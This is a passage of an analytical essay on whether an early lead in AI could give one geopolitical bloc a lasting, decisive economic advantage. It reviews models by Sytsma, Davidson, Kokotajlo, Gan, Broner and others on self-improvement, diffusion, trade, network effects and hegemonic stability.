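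Sytsma's own summary states that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". That is hard to square with the 5%.

The top of the range also rests on a questionable calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy, and assumes that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which gives about 0.5 a year. But this number measures how fast a gap would open between a bloc with automated research and one without it, while λx in the equations measures how much *faster* the gap grows as it gets wider. The calculation seems to belong with φ, the head start, which fades.

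The model also simplifies by giving the same bloc the head start in technology, deployment and hardware. Today the United States leads in models and chips, but perhaps not in deployment. If hardware is plentiful, β equals ρ, and λx equals λz, adding the two equations shows that the outcome depends only on the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. In that case, a bloc with better models would become the follower if its rival's lead in deployment were larger than its own lead in technology.

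### Can the follower still stop it?

Sytsma also let the follower react. He took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, restarted each from the point where the leader became five times richer, and changed some parameters to represent a policy.

Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The strong version cuts β and μ by 30%, raises τ by 60%, and lowers λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, which mainly reduces ρ.

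| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps averted, with self-improvement | Hundredfold gaps averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average in the self-improving runs where it failed. Without self-improvement, denial disrupts several links of the loop at once and can return the system to conditions where leads fade.

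"Averted" means only that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20, so a follower might still be forty times poorer. The contrast between the two columns also depends heavily on the size of the policies Sytsma chose. Lowering λx by 0.06 can't do much when the runs draw values as high as 0.50. The 11.5% therefore doesn't show that a stronger policy would fail under self-improvement.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That may be true in the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial that starts early averts about 25% of hundredfold gaps. The evidence from the other runs is much less clear. At a fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial triples the success rate, and strong denial works about as well if it starts a little later.

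It is also unclear whether a follower could carry out such a policy. Today the leader is the one restricting chips. China could respond by withholding the minerals it refines, but a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income per person might have little else to withhold. But the equations contain only the gaps between the blocs, so lowering λx could equally represent a follower that copies faster, which looks like a more realistic response.

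### Is technology feeding on itself?

The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the model. Self-improvement raises λx and diffusion lowers it, so for a lead to last, self-improvement must be strong enough to outpace diffusion as well as to accelerate progress.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more researchers or computing power. Discoveries usually become harder to find as a field advances, but better AI makes the search more productive. They calculate that the second effect outweighs the first if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For the period since coding agents appeared, they roughly estimate the gain per point at 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

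On those numbers, AI does not yet sustain its own acceleration, and λx would be negative even before counting diffusion. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and their paper came out two months before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic, so the 9% may already be too low.

Fast progress can occur without self-amplification, so METR's finding doesn't settle the matter. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes the two using a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. The number is the boost that each improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements lead to larger improvements when it is above 1, and their effects die away when it is below 1. More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing this number, and progress in a system that has just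 passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can also be temporary. As researchers use up the opportunities in one approach to AI, progress gets harder and the number falls below 1 again, until a new approach opens up. Sytsma's model instead keeps λx constant for 20 years.

The size of the lead depends heavily on how long the amplifying period lasts. With λx at 0.3 and no help from deployment, a leader that starts 28% ahead would be about three times ahead after five years and about 150 times ahead after ten. If the amplification stopped after five years and copying resumed, the lead could still fade, but after ten years the leader would have had a long time to use its advantage in other ways.

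Burtsev's work also raises the possibility that improvements passing between rivals could make progress self-amplifying for both, even if neither could manage it alone. A model that tracks only the gap can't capture this. Suppose that in each of two blocs, an improvement generates 0.7 of a further improvement at home and 0.45 in the rival bloc. The total is 1.15, which is above 1, so progress accelerates in both blocs. The gap depends on the difference, 0.25, which is below 1, so it closes. If the leader then cut off all exchange, the gap would close more slowly, but progress would stop amplifying itself because each bloc would be left with only 0.7.

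AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere, so a bloc could have a runaway lead in research but a fairly ordinary lead in income. Cunningham and colleagues treat these narrow and broad capabilities separately, whereas Sytsma uses a single technology gap.

### How fast does technology leak?

Sytsma bases the diffusion end of the λx range on how quickly research knowledge loses its value in other industries, usually about 15% a year. The lowest value he allows, −0.30, would halve a technology gap in a little over two years.

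AI probably leaks faster than that. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In his main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap a month. That corresponds to a λx of about −1.3 a year, more than four times as strong as Sytsma's limit. Gan chose the 10.6% rate to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it.

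The present lag provides a rough check on Sytsma's limit of 0.30. If a follower stays *L* years behind and gets a share *s* of its progress from diffusion, diffusion must be closing the gap at a rate of *s*/*L* a year. With a steady lag of six months, a rate of 0.30 would mean that only 15% of the follower's progress came from the leader. That share seems low for Chinese developers, because they are short of computing power and have many ways to learn from their American rivals.

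Faster diffusion can make a lead fade when it would otherwise grow. With β, ρ, μ, λz and λh at the middle of their ranges and λx at −0.15, the lead grows easily when hardware is plentiful, since β × ρ is 0.25 and λx × λz is only 0.03. When hardware is scarce, the two sides of the condition are almost equal, at 0.026 and 0.028, so scarce hardware probably explains most of the leads that fade in the simulations. If λx is −1.3 instead, the right-hand side rises to 0.29 with plentiful hardware and 0.24 with scarce hardware, and the lead fades in both cases.

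This comparison may overstate the follower's chances. Gan's gap is in frontier AI research, while Sytsma's is in the technology of a whole economy, which can lag far behind the best model its companies have copied. Diffusion also depends partly on the leader, whose secrecy and export controls raise λx.

Fast diffusion doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up, either. In Gan's model, a leader that advances at a steady speed ν against a follower whose own research advances at speed *a* ends up with a constant gap of (ν − *a*)/δ, where δ is the rate of diffusion. The leader stays ahead because it keeps producing new things to copy. Sytsma's stable runs return to parity only because he makes every head start fade. If the leader kept a permanent research edge of 0.5 a year, and nothing else added to the gap, it would end up about 36 times ahead with λx at −0.14 but only about 1.5 times ahead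 with λx at −1.3. A lead can therefore last without growing, and the 1.5-fold lead looks much like the present one.

### What straight lines leave out

Sytsma's equations are linear, so each feedback is equally strong whether the leader is twice or a thousand times as rich. He concedes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would keep growing, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large but finite gap.

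We can't tell from the model how large the gap would become. Suppose that λx starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.05 for each unit by which the technology gap grows. The gap would level off at 5, with the leader about 150 times ahead. If λx fell by 0.25 per unit instead, the gap would level off at 1, with the leader less than three times ahead. λx could also rise as the gap grows. A wide gap gives the follower more to copy, but a follower that has become very poor by comparison may lack the engineers and data centres to make use of it.

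Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under human control, and he leaves out politics. The two blocs never change their membership and don't buy each other's AI. No third country can switch sides, and the follower can't form an alliance to pool its resources. The model therefore bears only on claim A, that a lead can become decisive. Because the gap is a ratio, it could grow to a hundredfold while the follower became richer than ever before. Whether a country would suffer by staying outside the leader's system depends on its outside option, which doesn't appear in the equations.

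## Could one bloc outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's model includes the gap between two blocs but not the size of either one. Size is central to an August 2025 argument by Tom Davidson of Forethought, who asks whether growth after AGI could become so fast that the leading country makes all others economically irrelevant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He tentatively answers yes, provided the leader stops others from copying it, and bases this answer on an argument about how growth might change.

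### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

AGI could break this pattern by letting a country turn its output directly into more labour. Today a rich country can't simply buy itself another ten million engineers. With AGI, it could build chips and robots that do engineers' work, then use what they produce to build more. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

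*Y* = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* × *Y*0 × *t*)

Here *Y*0 is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two economies that don't trade with each other start at 60 and 40.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
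| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

As with a lead in capability, the ratio between the two economies grows while the smaller one stays about eight years behind. The smaller economy reaches 60 after about eight years, and it would reach 600 about eight years after the larger one did.

The equation gives infinite output shortly before year 17, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. But the argument works with much slower growth. An economy that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth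 much.

### A second Great Divergence?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considers the milder possibility that AI will cause a second Great Divergence. The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest.

In one collection of forecasts, AI raises output by between about 1% and 45%, mostly over ten years. Even a 45% gain wouldn't let one country outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, gained the full 45% and no other country gained anything, its share would rise to about 33%.

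These forecasts all assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, though it cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that machines able to do every human task would raise growth to 45% *a year*. Its paper is therefore weak evidence against Davidson's argument, which concerns AI that can replace more human labour than most of its forecasts assume.

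The Council's data point more to a divergence between rich and poor countries than to one between the United States and everyone else. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. But seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use. Anthropic (2025) found that AI use rises strongly with national income, which could reverse poorer countries' catching up of recent decades if the heaviest users gain the most.

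### The leader needs half the world

Trade weakens the simple version of Davidson's argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other 75% formed a trading bloc and got AGI at the same time, that bloc would outgrow the United States. With *k* at 0.001, the American share would fall to 10% in ten years. A leading country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can exclude the others without falling behind.

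Davidson thinks one country might outgrow the rest of the world by being first to AGI. He points out that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 73% of the world total. By the same calculation, China would go from about 20% to two-thirds.

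This comparison shows that large shifts can happen, but it's a poor guide to how large the next one would be. Britain's share of world output took four centuries to rise from 1% to 8%, starting long before the Industrial Revolution, and never came close to half. Most of the world economy remained outside Britain, where other countries could trade with one another. Britain also later lost its lead.

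A coalition looks more plausible, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But a coalition can lose members. If a bloc with 55% of world output lost countries producing 10% to its rival, it would risk being outgrown itself. Members whose departure could shift the majority would have a lot of bargaining power.

### The cost of cutting ties

No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to repeat decades of work on lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could threaten to leave and bargain for terms that preserved its advantage. It could also withdraw gradually, which he thinks is especially plausible.

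He argues that the leader might accept even a severe loss because it would be brief. If output doubled every year, an economy that lost two-thirds of its output would recover in about 19 months.

Timing matters more than this suggests, because in his equation a smaller economy also grows more slowly. In the example above, a leader that fell from 60 to 20 at the start would need 33 years to get back to 60. A leader that waited until it reached 600 and then fell to 200 would recover in just over three years. The equation may exaggerate how long the early recovery would take, since rebuilding a known technology is easier than inventing it. Still, the leader has a strong reason to keep trading until its growth is very fast, which gives other countries more time to copy it.

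### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that the rest of the world could catch up by copying the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies that richer countries had already developed. AI offers many ways to do the same. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

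To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. The country would end up poorer than it could have been, but with a larger share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this by default, partly because many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. The United States might do it if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

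Without such an effort, he expects technology to spread widely. AGI would supply an enormous amount of thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials. Most of those are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory might build better robots by following instructions from American AI systems. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

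The forecaster Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that leaks would matter less for AI than they did in the Industrial Revolution. Spies then had decades and a whole economy to steal from, whereas a single company might hoard its AI discoveries for the few months or years that matter. In reply to Davidson, he added that people copy at human speed. If the leader is advancing 100 times as fast as usual and a German engineer takes a year to learn how to make a new product, the product is by then, in effect, a century out of date.

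Davidson answered that the German engineer would have AI too, bought from an American or Chinese company, and that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo expects the AI on sale to be far worse than what the leader keeps for itself. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because the answer depends on how far ahead the leader gets before AI progress slows and whether its companies sell their best systems.

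In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo also corrected a mistake in his 2019 argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. A company with 30 ideas nobody else has, in a field that finds 10 a year, is three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

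Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, with the second always the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. In AI, the wind is research that everyone can use, so a leader that relies on it probably can't hold its lead in time, but one that makes most of its own discoveries and keeps them secret can. A shorter lead might still be enough for dominance, because he also thinks the lead needed shrinks as progress speeds up.

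The assumptions in the main scenario of Gan's model imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stopped advancing, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Secrecy that halved the rate of diffusion would lengthen that to only 14.9 months, because copying contributes less as the gap closes and the follower's own research accounts for more of its progress. Secrecy helps the leader more if it keeps advancing. If both sides do research at a steady pace, halving diffusion doubles the gap that the leader can maintain.

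### Who would be left out next?

A coalition that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join.

He suggests they might join anyway because they accept the risk, can use AI to make binding promises, or share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely. If the leader is a single country, its government can also stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most compelling reasons, but government power doesn't help a coalition of sovereign states such as Pax Silica. Smaller members would have to trust the United States not to leave them behind once it no longer needed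 their factories.

A country with nuclear weapons could fall very far behind economically and still refuse to join the leader's system. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he should have addressed this, but replied that a huge economic lead would probably bring a technological lead that could eventually defeat a nuclear deterrent.

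### Staying ahead while selling abroad

Davidson's conclusion makes claims A and C harder to reconcile. If countries join the leader's system because of its lead and then learn from its technology, the lead shrinks. It may last only if the blocs stay separate.

American policy aims both to keep the country ahead in AI and to sell its AI abroad. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a strategy of global dominance through technology exports. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and says these measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It also supports exporting American AI to the rest of the world. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies.

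The United States would face no contradiction if it could sell to everyone except China, but excluding China is hard in practice. Chinese companies already rent American chips in third countries, and anyone who can use a model in Brazil can collect its outputs for a developer in China. China may face a similar choice about its own technology. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models.

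*The Closing Window to Win*, by the American think tank FAI, argues that sales can also strengthen the leader, because the country whose companies win world markets will earn more money to spend on research and computing power. In Gan's model, the steady gap equals the leader's advantage in research speed divided by the rate of diffusion, so sales widen the gap only if they increase that advantage by a larger proportion than they increase diffusion through extra copying.

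Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a year, the follower's own research adds 0.4, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 1.2 a year. The gap settles at 0.5. If foreign revenue raised the leader's speed by 20%, its advantage in research speed would grow from 0.6 to 0.8, an increase of a third. Selling abroad would then widen the lead as long as it raised diffusion by less than a third. When the two sides' research speeds are close, a small increase in the leader's speed can produce a much larger percentage increase in its advantage, so selling abroad doesn't always erode a lead. But nobody has measured how much foreign sales add to either research or diffusion.

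The leader could also sell the use of its AI while keeping the models and most of the chips at home. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a simple equation for a country that uses foreign models over the internet. In that equation, the effectiveness of the AI the country uses moves towards the world frontier, and it moves faster if the country is open to trade and has the skills and industries to use the technology. If the gap closed at 20% a year and the frontier stood still, half the gap would be gone in about three and a half years.

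That equation describes how well a country can use AI, not how well it can build it. A country could run its hospitals and factories on near-frontier models and still have no way to replace them if the leader cut it off. The leader can therefore admit other countries without giving them everything they'd need to compete. Some know-how would still spread, because customers can train models on the outputs and learn from the physical products that AI helps them make.

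It's less clear that the leader's economy would keep growing faster than its customers'. To increase its share, a leader with 60% of the combined output would have to take more than 60% of the output that trade adds. Davidson thinks that if several American companies compete, the German manufacturers they serve might keep most of the gains. A single supplier could charge monopoly prices, and might instruct its AI not to help customers copy its technology. Kokotajlo expects that superintelligent systems owned by several companies would still find ways to coordinate and take most of the gains. But foreign governments could tax production within their borders. Selling access therefore seems a better way to preserve a lead in AI than to outgrow the customers.

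Amodei's sequence, in which the leader admits others only once its advantage is secure, would be safer if the leader first acquired an asset it would keep even after others copied its technology. Without one, the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. Davidson's example of such an asset is the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space, and a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would keep them after the others caught up. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

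In the version of his scenario that Davidson finds most likely, the members of a US-led coalition trade freely with each other and shut out authoritarian countries. Third countries could join, so claim C would hold for them. China couldn't join, and the coalition would have a reason to keep it out as long as the coalition's lead depended on secrecy.

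## Why would a decisive lead draw other countries in?

In the coalition that Davidson thinks most likely, third countries would be free to join the leader's system. Claim B is that a decisive lead would make the disadvantages of staying out too great for them. This is partly because the leader would have better technology, but each country's choice also depends on what the others choose, so a lead that attracts a few countries can make it harder for the rest to stay out.

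### Why markets tip

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three ways this can happen. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits even an owner who never contacts another user. A common car model is easier to repair because more mechanics know how it works.

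Nvidia's CUDA platform is an example of the software kind. Programmers write for the chips that most companies own, and companies buy the chips that run the most programs. Network effects are probably weaker for AI models, because a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer is useful to a hospital even if no other hospital has it.

A market "tips" when one system takes nearly all of it. In Katz and Shapiro's model, one firm can take the whole market only if a large network is worth at least as much to each user as the product alone is worth to the buyer who values it most. Telephones easily meet that condition, CUDA might, and a chatbot probably doesn't.

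Buyers' expectations also matter, because buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will become. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which helps it to dominate. The same products at the same costs can therefore lead to a monopoly or a shared market, depending on what buyers expect. This gives both Washington and Beijing a reason to advertise how many countries have joined their blocs.

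A small network can escape its disadvantage by becoming compatible with a large one. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. A good enough translator would likewise let Huawei's chips run software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with small networks tend to want compatibility, while firms with large networks tend to resist it, even when it would benefit society as a whole.

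*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how luck can decide which technology wins. In its model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people use it. If A gets far enough ahead, even the buyers who prefer B choose A, and B gets no more buyers.

Suppose A's supporters would give up once B was 10 buyers ahead, but B's would hold out until A was 30 ahead. B then has a 75% chance of taking the market, only because its supporters are more stubborn.

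The winning technology need not be the better one. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1873, when its inventor arranged the letters to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists learned it and employers bought it, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. The published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such an outcome.

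A market doesn't always tip completely, though. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use eventually level off. The buyers in his model can also choose either technology, whereas China's state-funded data centres have to use domestic chips however popular Nvidia becomes. An American system could therefore win every market outside China without displacing the Chinese system at home.

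Margolis and a co-author argue that economists have applied the idea too freely, because ownership and contracts can solve many of the supposed problems. For example, the owner of a promising system can pay early users to adopt it. The United States already does something similar by offering loans and guarantees for AI exports, and China could too.

Nobody seems to have measured how strong network effects are in AI. The rapid rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that these effects are weak for models. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its customers are probably among the least locked in.

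### How far ahead must the leader be?

A simple formula can combine these forces. It is an original illustration rather than a published model, and its numbers are invented. A country joins the leader's system if:

quality gap > *c* − *b* × (*s*L − *s*F)

The quality gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's, in arbitrary units. *c* is the cost of switching to the leader's system and then depending on another country for it. *b* is the strength of the network benefit, and *s*L and *s*F are the leader's and follower's shares of adopters.

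Let *b* be 2 and *c* be 5. When the two sides have equal shares, a country joins only if the quality gap is more than 5. Once the leader has 80% of adopters and the follower 20%, the required gap falls to 5 − 2 × 0.6, or 3.8. Even if every other country had joined, the last one would still need a gap of more than 3, so popularity alone wouldn't draw it in.

Real countries would face different costs. The table shows what share of countries would join if *c* were spread evenly between 2 and 8 and every country had to pick one of the two systems.

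| Quality gap | No network benefit | *b* = 2 | *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.5 | 42% | 25% | 0% or 100% |
| 5.5 | 58% | 75% | 0% or 100% |
| 6.5 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

With *b* at 2, countries respond more sharply to quality, but they still join a few at a time. With *b* at 4, the market tips. At a gap of 5.5, it would be stable for all countries to join or for none to, so the outcome depends on what each expects the others to do. In this example, tipping requires *b* to be above 3, which is half the spread in costs.

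Tipping would also make integration outlast the lead that caused it. With *b* at 4, countries that all start outside join only if the gap exceeds 6, but once they have all joined, none leaves until the gap falls below 4. The cost of switching back would keep them in even longer. If network effects are this strong, the leader needs a large lead only for a while, and claim A could be true in a weaker form that doesn't require Sytsma's ever-growing gap.

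### Do dominant powers pull others into line?

A similar argument exists for whole economies. In 1973, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that an open and stable world economy needs a dominant power to lead it. Later in the decade, Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin developed this idea, called hegemonic stability theory. They stressed that the dominant power keeps markets open out of self-interest, because a large and efficient economy gains a lot from trade.

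The history broadly fits this argument. Trade flourished under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and under American dominance in the late twentieth, and it collapsed between the world wars, when no country was clearly in charge. But two hegemons are a very small sample. In the best-known objection, the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that international institutions can keep countries cooperating after the hegemon that built them has declined. If so, dominance may help start integration but not be needed to maintain it.

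Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, give the theory a mathematical form. Each country has its own preferred policies, on anything from product standards to the form of government, and it pays a cost for departing from them. But countries with similar policies trade more easily. Call the ratio of the cost to the trade benefit *R*, and measure the hegemon's size against all the small countries combined. The model then gives two conditions:

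- A fragmented world, where every country keeps its own policies, is stable if the hegemon's size is no more than *R*.
- An integrated world, where every country adopts the hegemon's policies, is stable if the hegemon's size is at least *R* − 1.

If *R* is 1.5, integration becomes possible when the hegemon is half the size of all the small countries combined, and unavoidable when it is more than one and a half times their combined size. Between those two sizes, either integration or separation can last.

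Some countries join even though integration makes them worse off. A country whose preferences are very different from the hegemon's might have preferred a fragmented world. But once its neighbours have adopted the hegemon's policies, it loses trade with all of them if it stays out. This is the strongest form of claim B, because staying out becomes worse for the country without the hegemon threatening anyone.

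The result changes if a second large power has opposite preferences. This rival prefers fragmentation when the hegemon is fairly small, and can cause it if the rival is large enough itself. If the hegemon is much larger, the rival would rather join, and by joining it can guarantee integration.

Current output shares put the world in the first situation. The United States produces about 25% of world output, China about 20% and everyone else 55%, which makes the American economy 0.45 on the model's scale and the Chinese economy 0.36. China then prefers fragmentation at every value of *R* that the model allows, and can guarantee it if *R* is above about 1.1. With *R* at 1.5, China would want to join only if the American economy were larger than those of all third countries combined, which would require American output to more than double relative to theirs. That is a much bigger change than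 a few months' lead in AI would bring, but well within the growth that Davidson imagines.

Broner and colleagues also consider a hegemon that can refuse to trade with countries that keep their own policies, or with anyone who trades with them. These threats work best for a medium-sized hegemon, since a small one would attract too few followers and a very large one wouldn't need threats. The threats divide the world into blocs, and a rival that grows large enough eventually leaves anyway.

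### What 77,000 treaties show

To test the theory, Broner and colleagues collected about 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020 and used them to measure how closely countries' policies align. They found that being a hegemon raises a country's share of the world's new treaties by 5 to 8 percentage points, after accounting for its population and exports. That is a large increase, since even the largest powers sign only 10% to 25% of the total.

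They then compared treaties with trade. By their main estimate, a country that went from 26 to 47 treaties with the United States over 20 years, roughly the difference between Ethiopia and Belgium, would trade about 21% more with it. The exact calculation gives 16%. They got the higher figure by multiplying the percentage increase in treaties by a coefficient that applies to logarithms.

Even 16% is probably too high. Some pairs of countries have always been close, and these pairs sign more treaties and also trade more. When Broner and colleagues account for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient falls from 0.255 to 0.102, and the same increase in treaties goes with only about 6% more trade. When they also account for tariffs and trade agreements, using data since 1988, the figure is about 4%.

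The treaties also offer a direct test of whether one country's alignment affects its trade with others. Two countries that both sign an unusually large share of their treaties with the United States trade about 5% more *with each other* than their own treaties would predict. Claim B depends on this kind of network effect, which seems real but modest. A 5% difference in trade would rarely persuade a government to change its policies.

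Treaties usually come before trade. In Western Europe after 1945 and in Eastern Europe after 1990, treaty-making increased sharply first, and exports rose afterward. Across the whole dataset, past treaties predict current trade, but treaties signed in the following ten years show no clear link to it. This makes it less likely that trade simply causes treaties.

These results don't show that treaties cause trade, and Broner and colleagues advise against reading them that way. The fall of communism, for example, led Eastern European countries to both sign treaties and trade with the West. Governments also sign treaties because they expect trade to grow. Counting treaties is also a crude measure, since a minor loan agreement counts as much as a major trade pact.

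Recent history also fits the theory less closely than the overall pattern does. On the power index that Broner and colleagues use, the American lead over the next most powerful country was largest in the 1990s, but new treaties fell sharply after 2001, when the United States was still well ahead. In the 2010s, much of the world signed more treaties with China than with the United States, although China was still the weaker of the two, so a rising power can attract partners before it takes the lead.

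### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht applies the case for joining the leading bloc to AI. He assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers capture most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate economic and strategic affairs. He argues that the 193 countries without a frontier developer then face most of AI's risks and may miss many of its benefits. A country's exporters must compete with foreign firms that use better AI, even if nobody in that country uses AI.

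In Leicht's view, these countries would keep growing and might live well by today's standards, but they would fall further and further behind and lose their influence over world affairs. A government that cares mainly about living standards could accept this, but one that fears a stronger neighbour could not.

He gives two reasons why a lag of a few months could have lasting effects. Companies close behind the frontier may run out of money and chips as training gets more expensive, so the lag may grow. And in some activities, such as cyberattacks, financial trading and large-scale services, no fixed level of AI is good enough. A bank's defences have to be better than the attacker's AI, even if they would have seemed impressive a year earlier. A handful of American firms have already had a head start. By late May 2026, they had been using Anthropic's most capable model for two months while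 foreign firms had no access.

A country might respond by protecting its own AI industry. Leicht thinks the protection would spread through the economy. If a government keeps out the best AI, its manufacturers have to use worse tools and become less competitive, so they need protection too, and then so do the companies that buy from them. Opening up again would become more painful the longer this continued.

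South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets. Leicht points out that countries like these were growing faster than the rest of the world, so they were catching up even while protected. Many of today's middle powers, by contrast, have ageing populations and would be cutting themselves off from an economy growing faster than their own.

This is a good argument against trying to protect everything, but a weaker one against keeping a cheap backup. A country can buy American AI for most purposes and still keep a few data centres that run open-weight models. Leicht is right that such a system wouldn't match the frontier, but it would give the country a better alternative to relying on the leader, and so could help it get better terms.

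Leicht himself advises countries to join early, while they have something to trade. They could offer sites, electricity and funding for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models those centres run. They could also specialize in things the leader needs, such as lithography machines, memory chips or advanced manufacturing. Leicht accepts that this means deep technological dependence, which is part of *c* in the formula above, but argues that the quality gap will come to outweigh it.

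### The cost of being cut off from capital

Countries that are behind in AI also need foreign money to catch up. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models what happens when political tension makes investing across borders more expensive. In the model, less capital reaches the lagging country, its currency falls, and imported AI equipment costs more. Its companies then have trouble borrowing, so they invest less and hire fewer people.

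The table shows how each group's lifetime consumption changes, compared with a world without fragmentation, if AI mostly replaces workers. The connectors are third countries, modeled on Mexico, that stay on fairly good terms with both blocs.

| Fragmentation | AI-advanced bloc | AI-lagging bloc | Connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −0.21% | −1.35% | +0.51% |
| Extreme | −1.86% | −6.48% | +0.08% |

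The lagging bloc loses several times as much as the advanced one, which supports claim B. But connector countries gain from a moderate split, because investment that can no longer flow directly between the blocs flows through them. They have little reason to join either side until the split becomes extreme.

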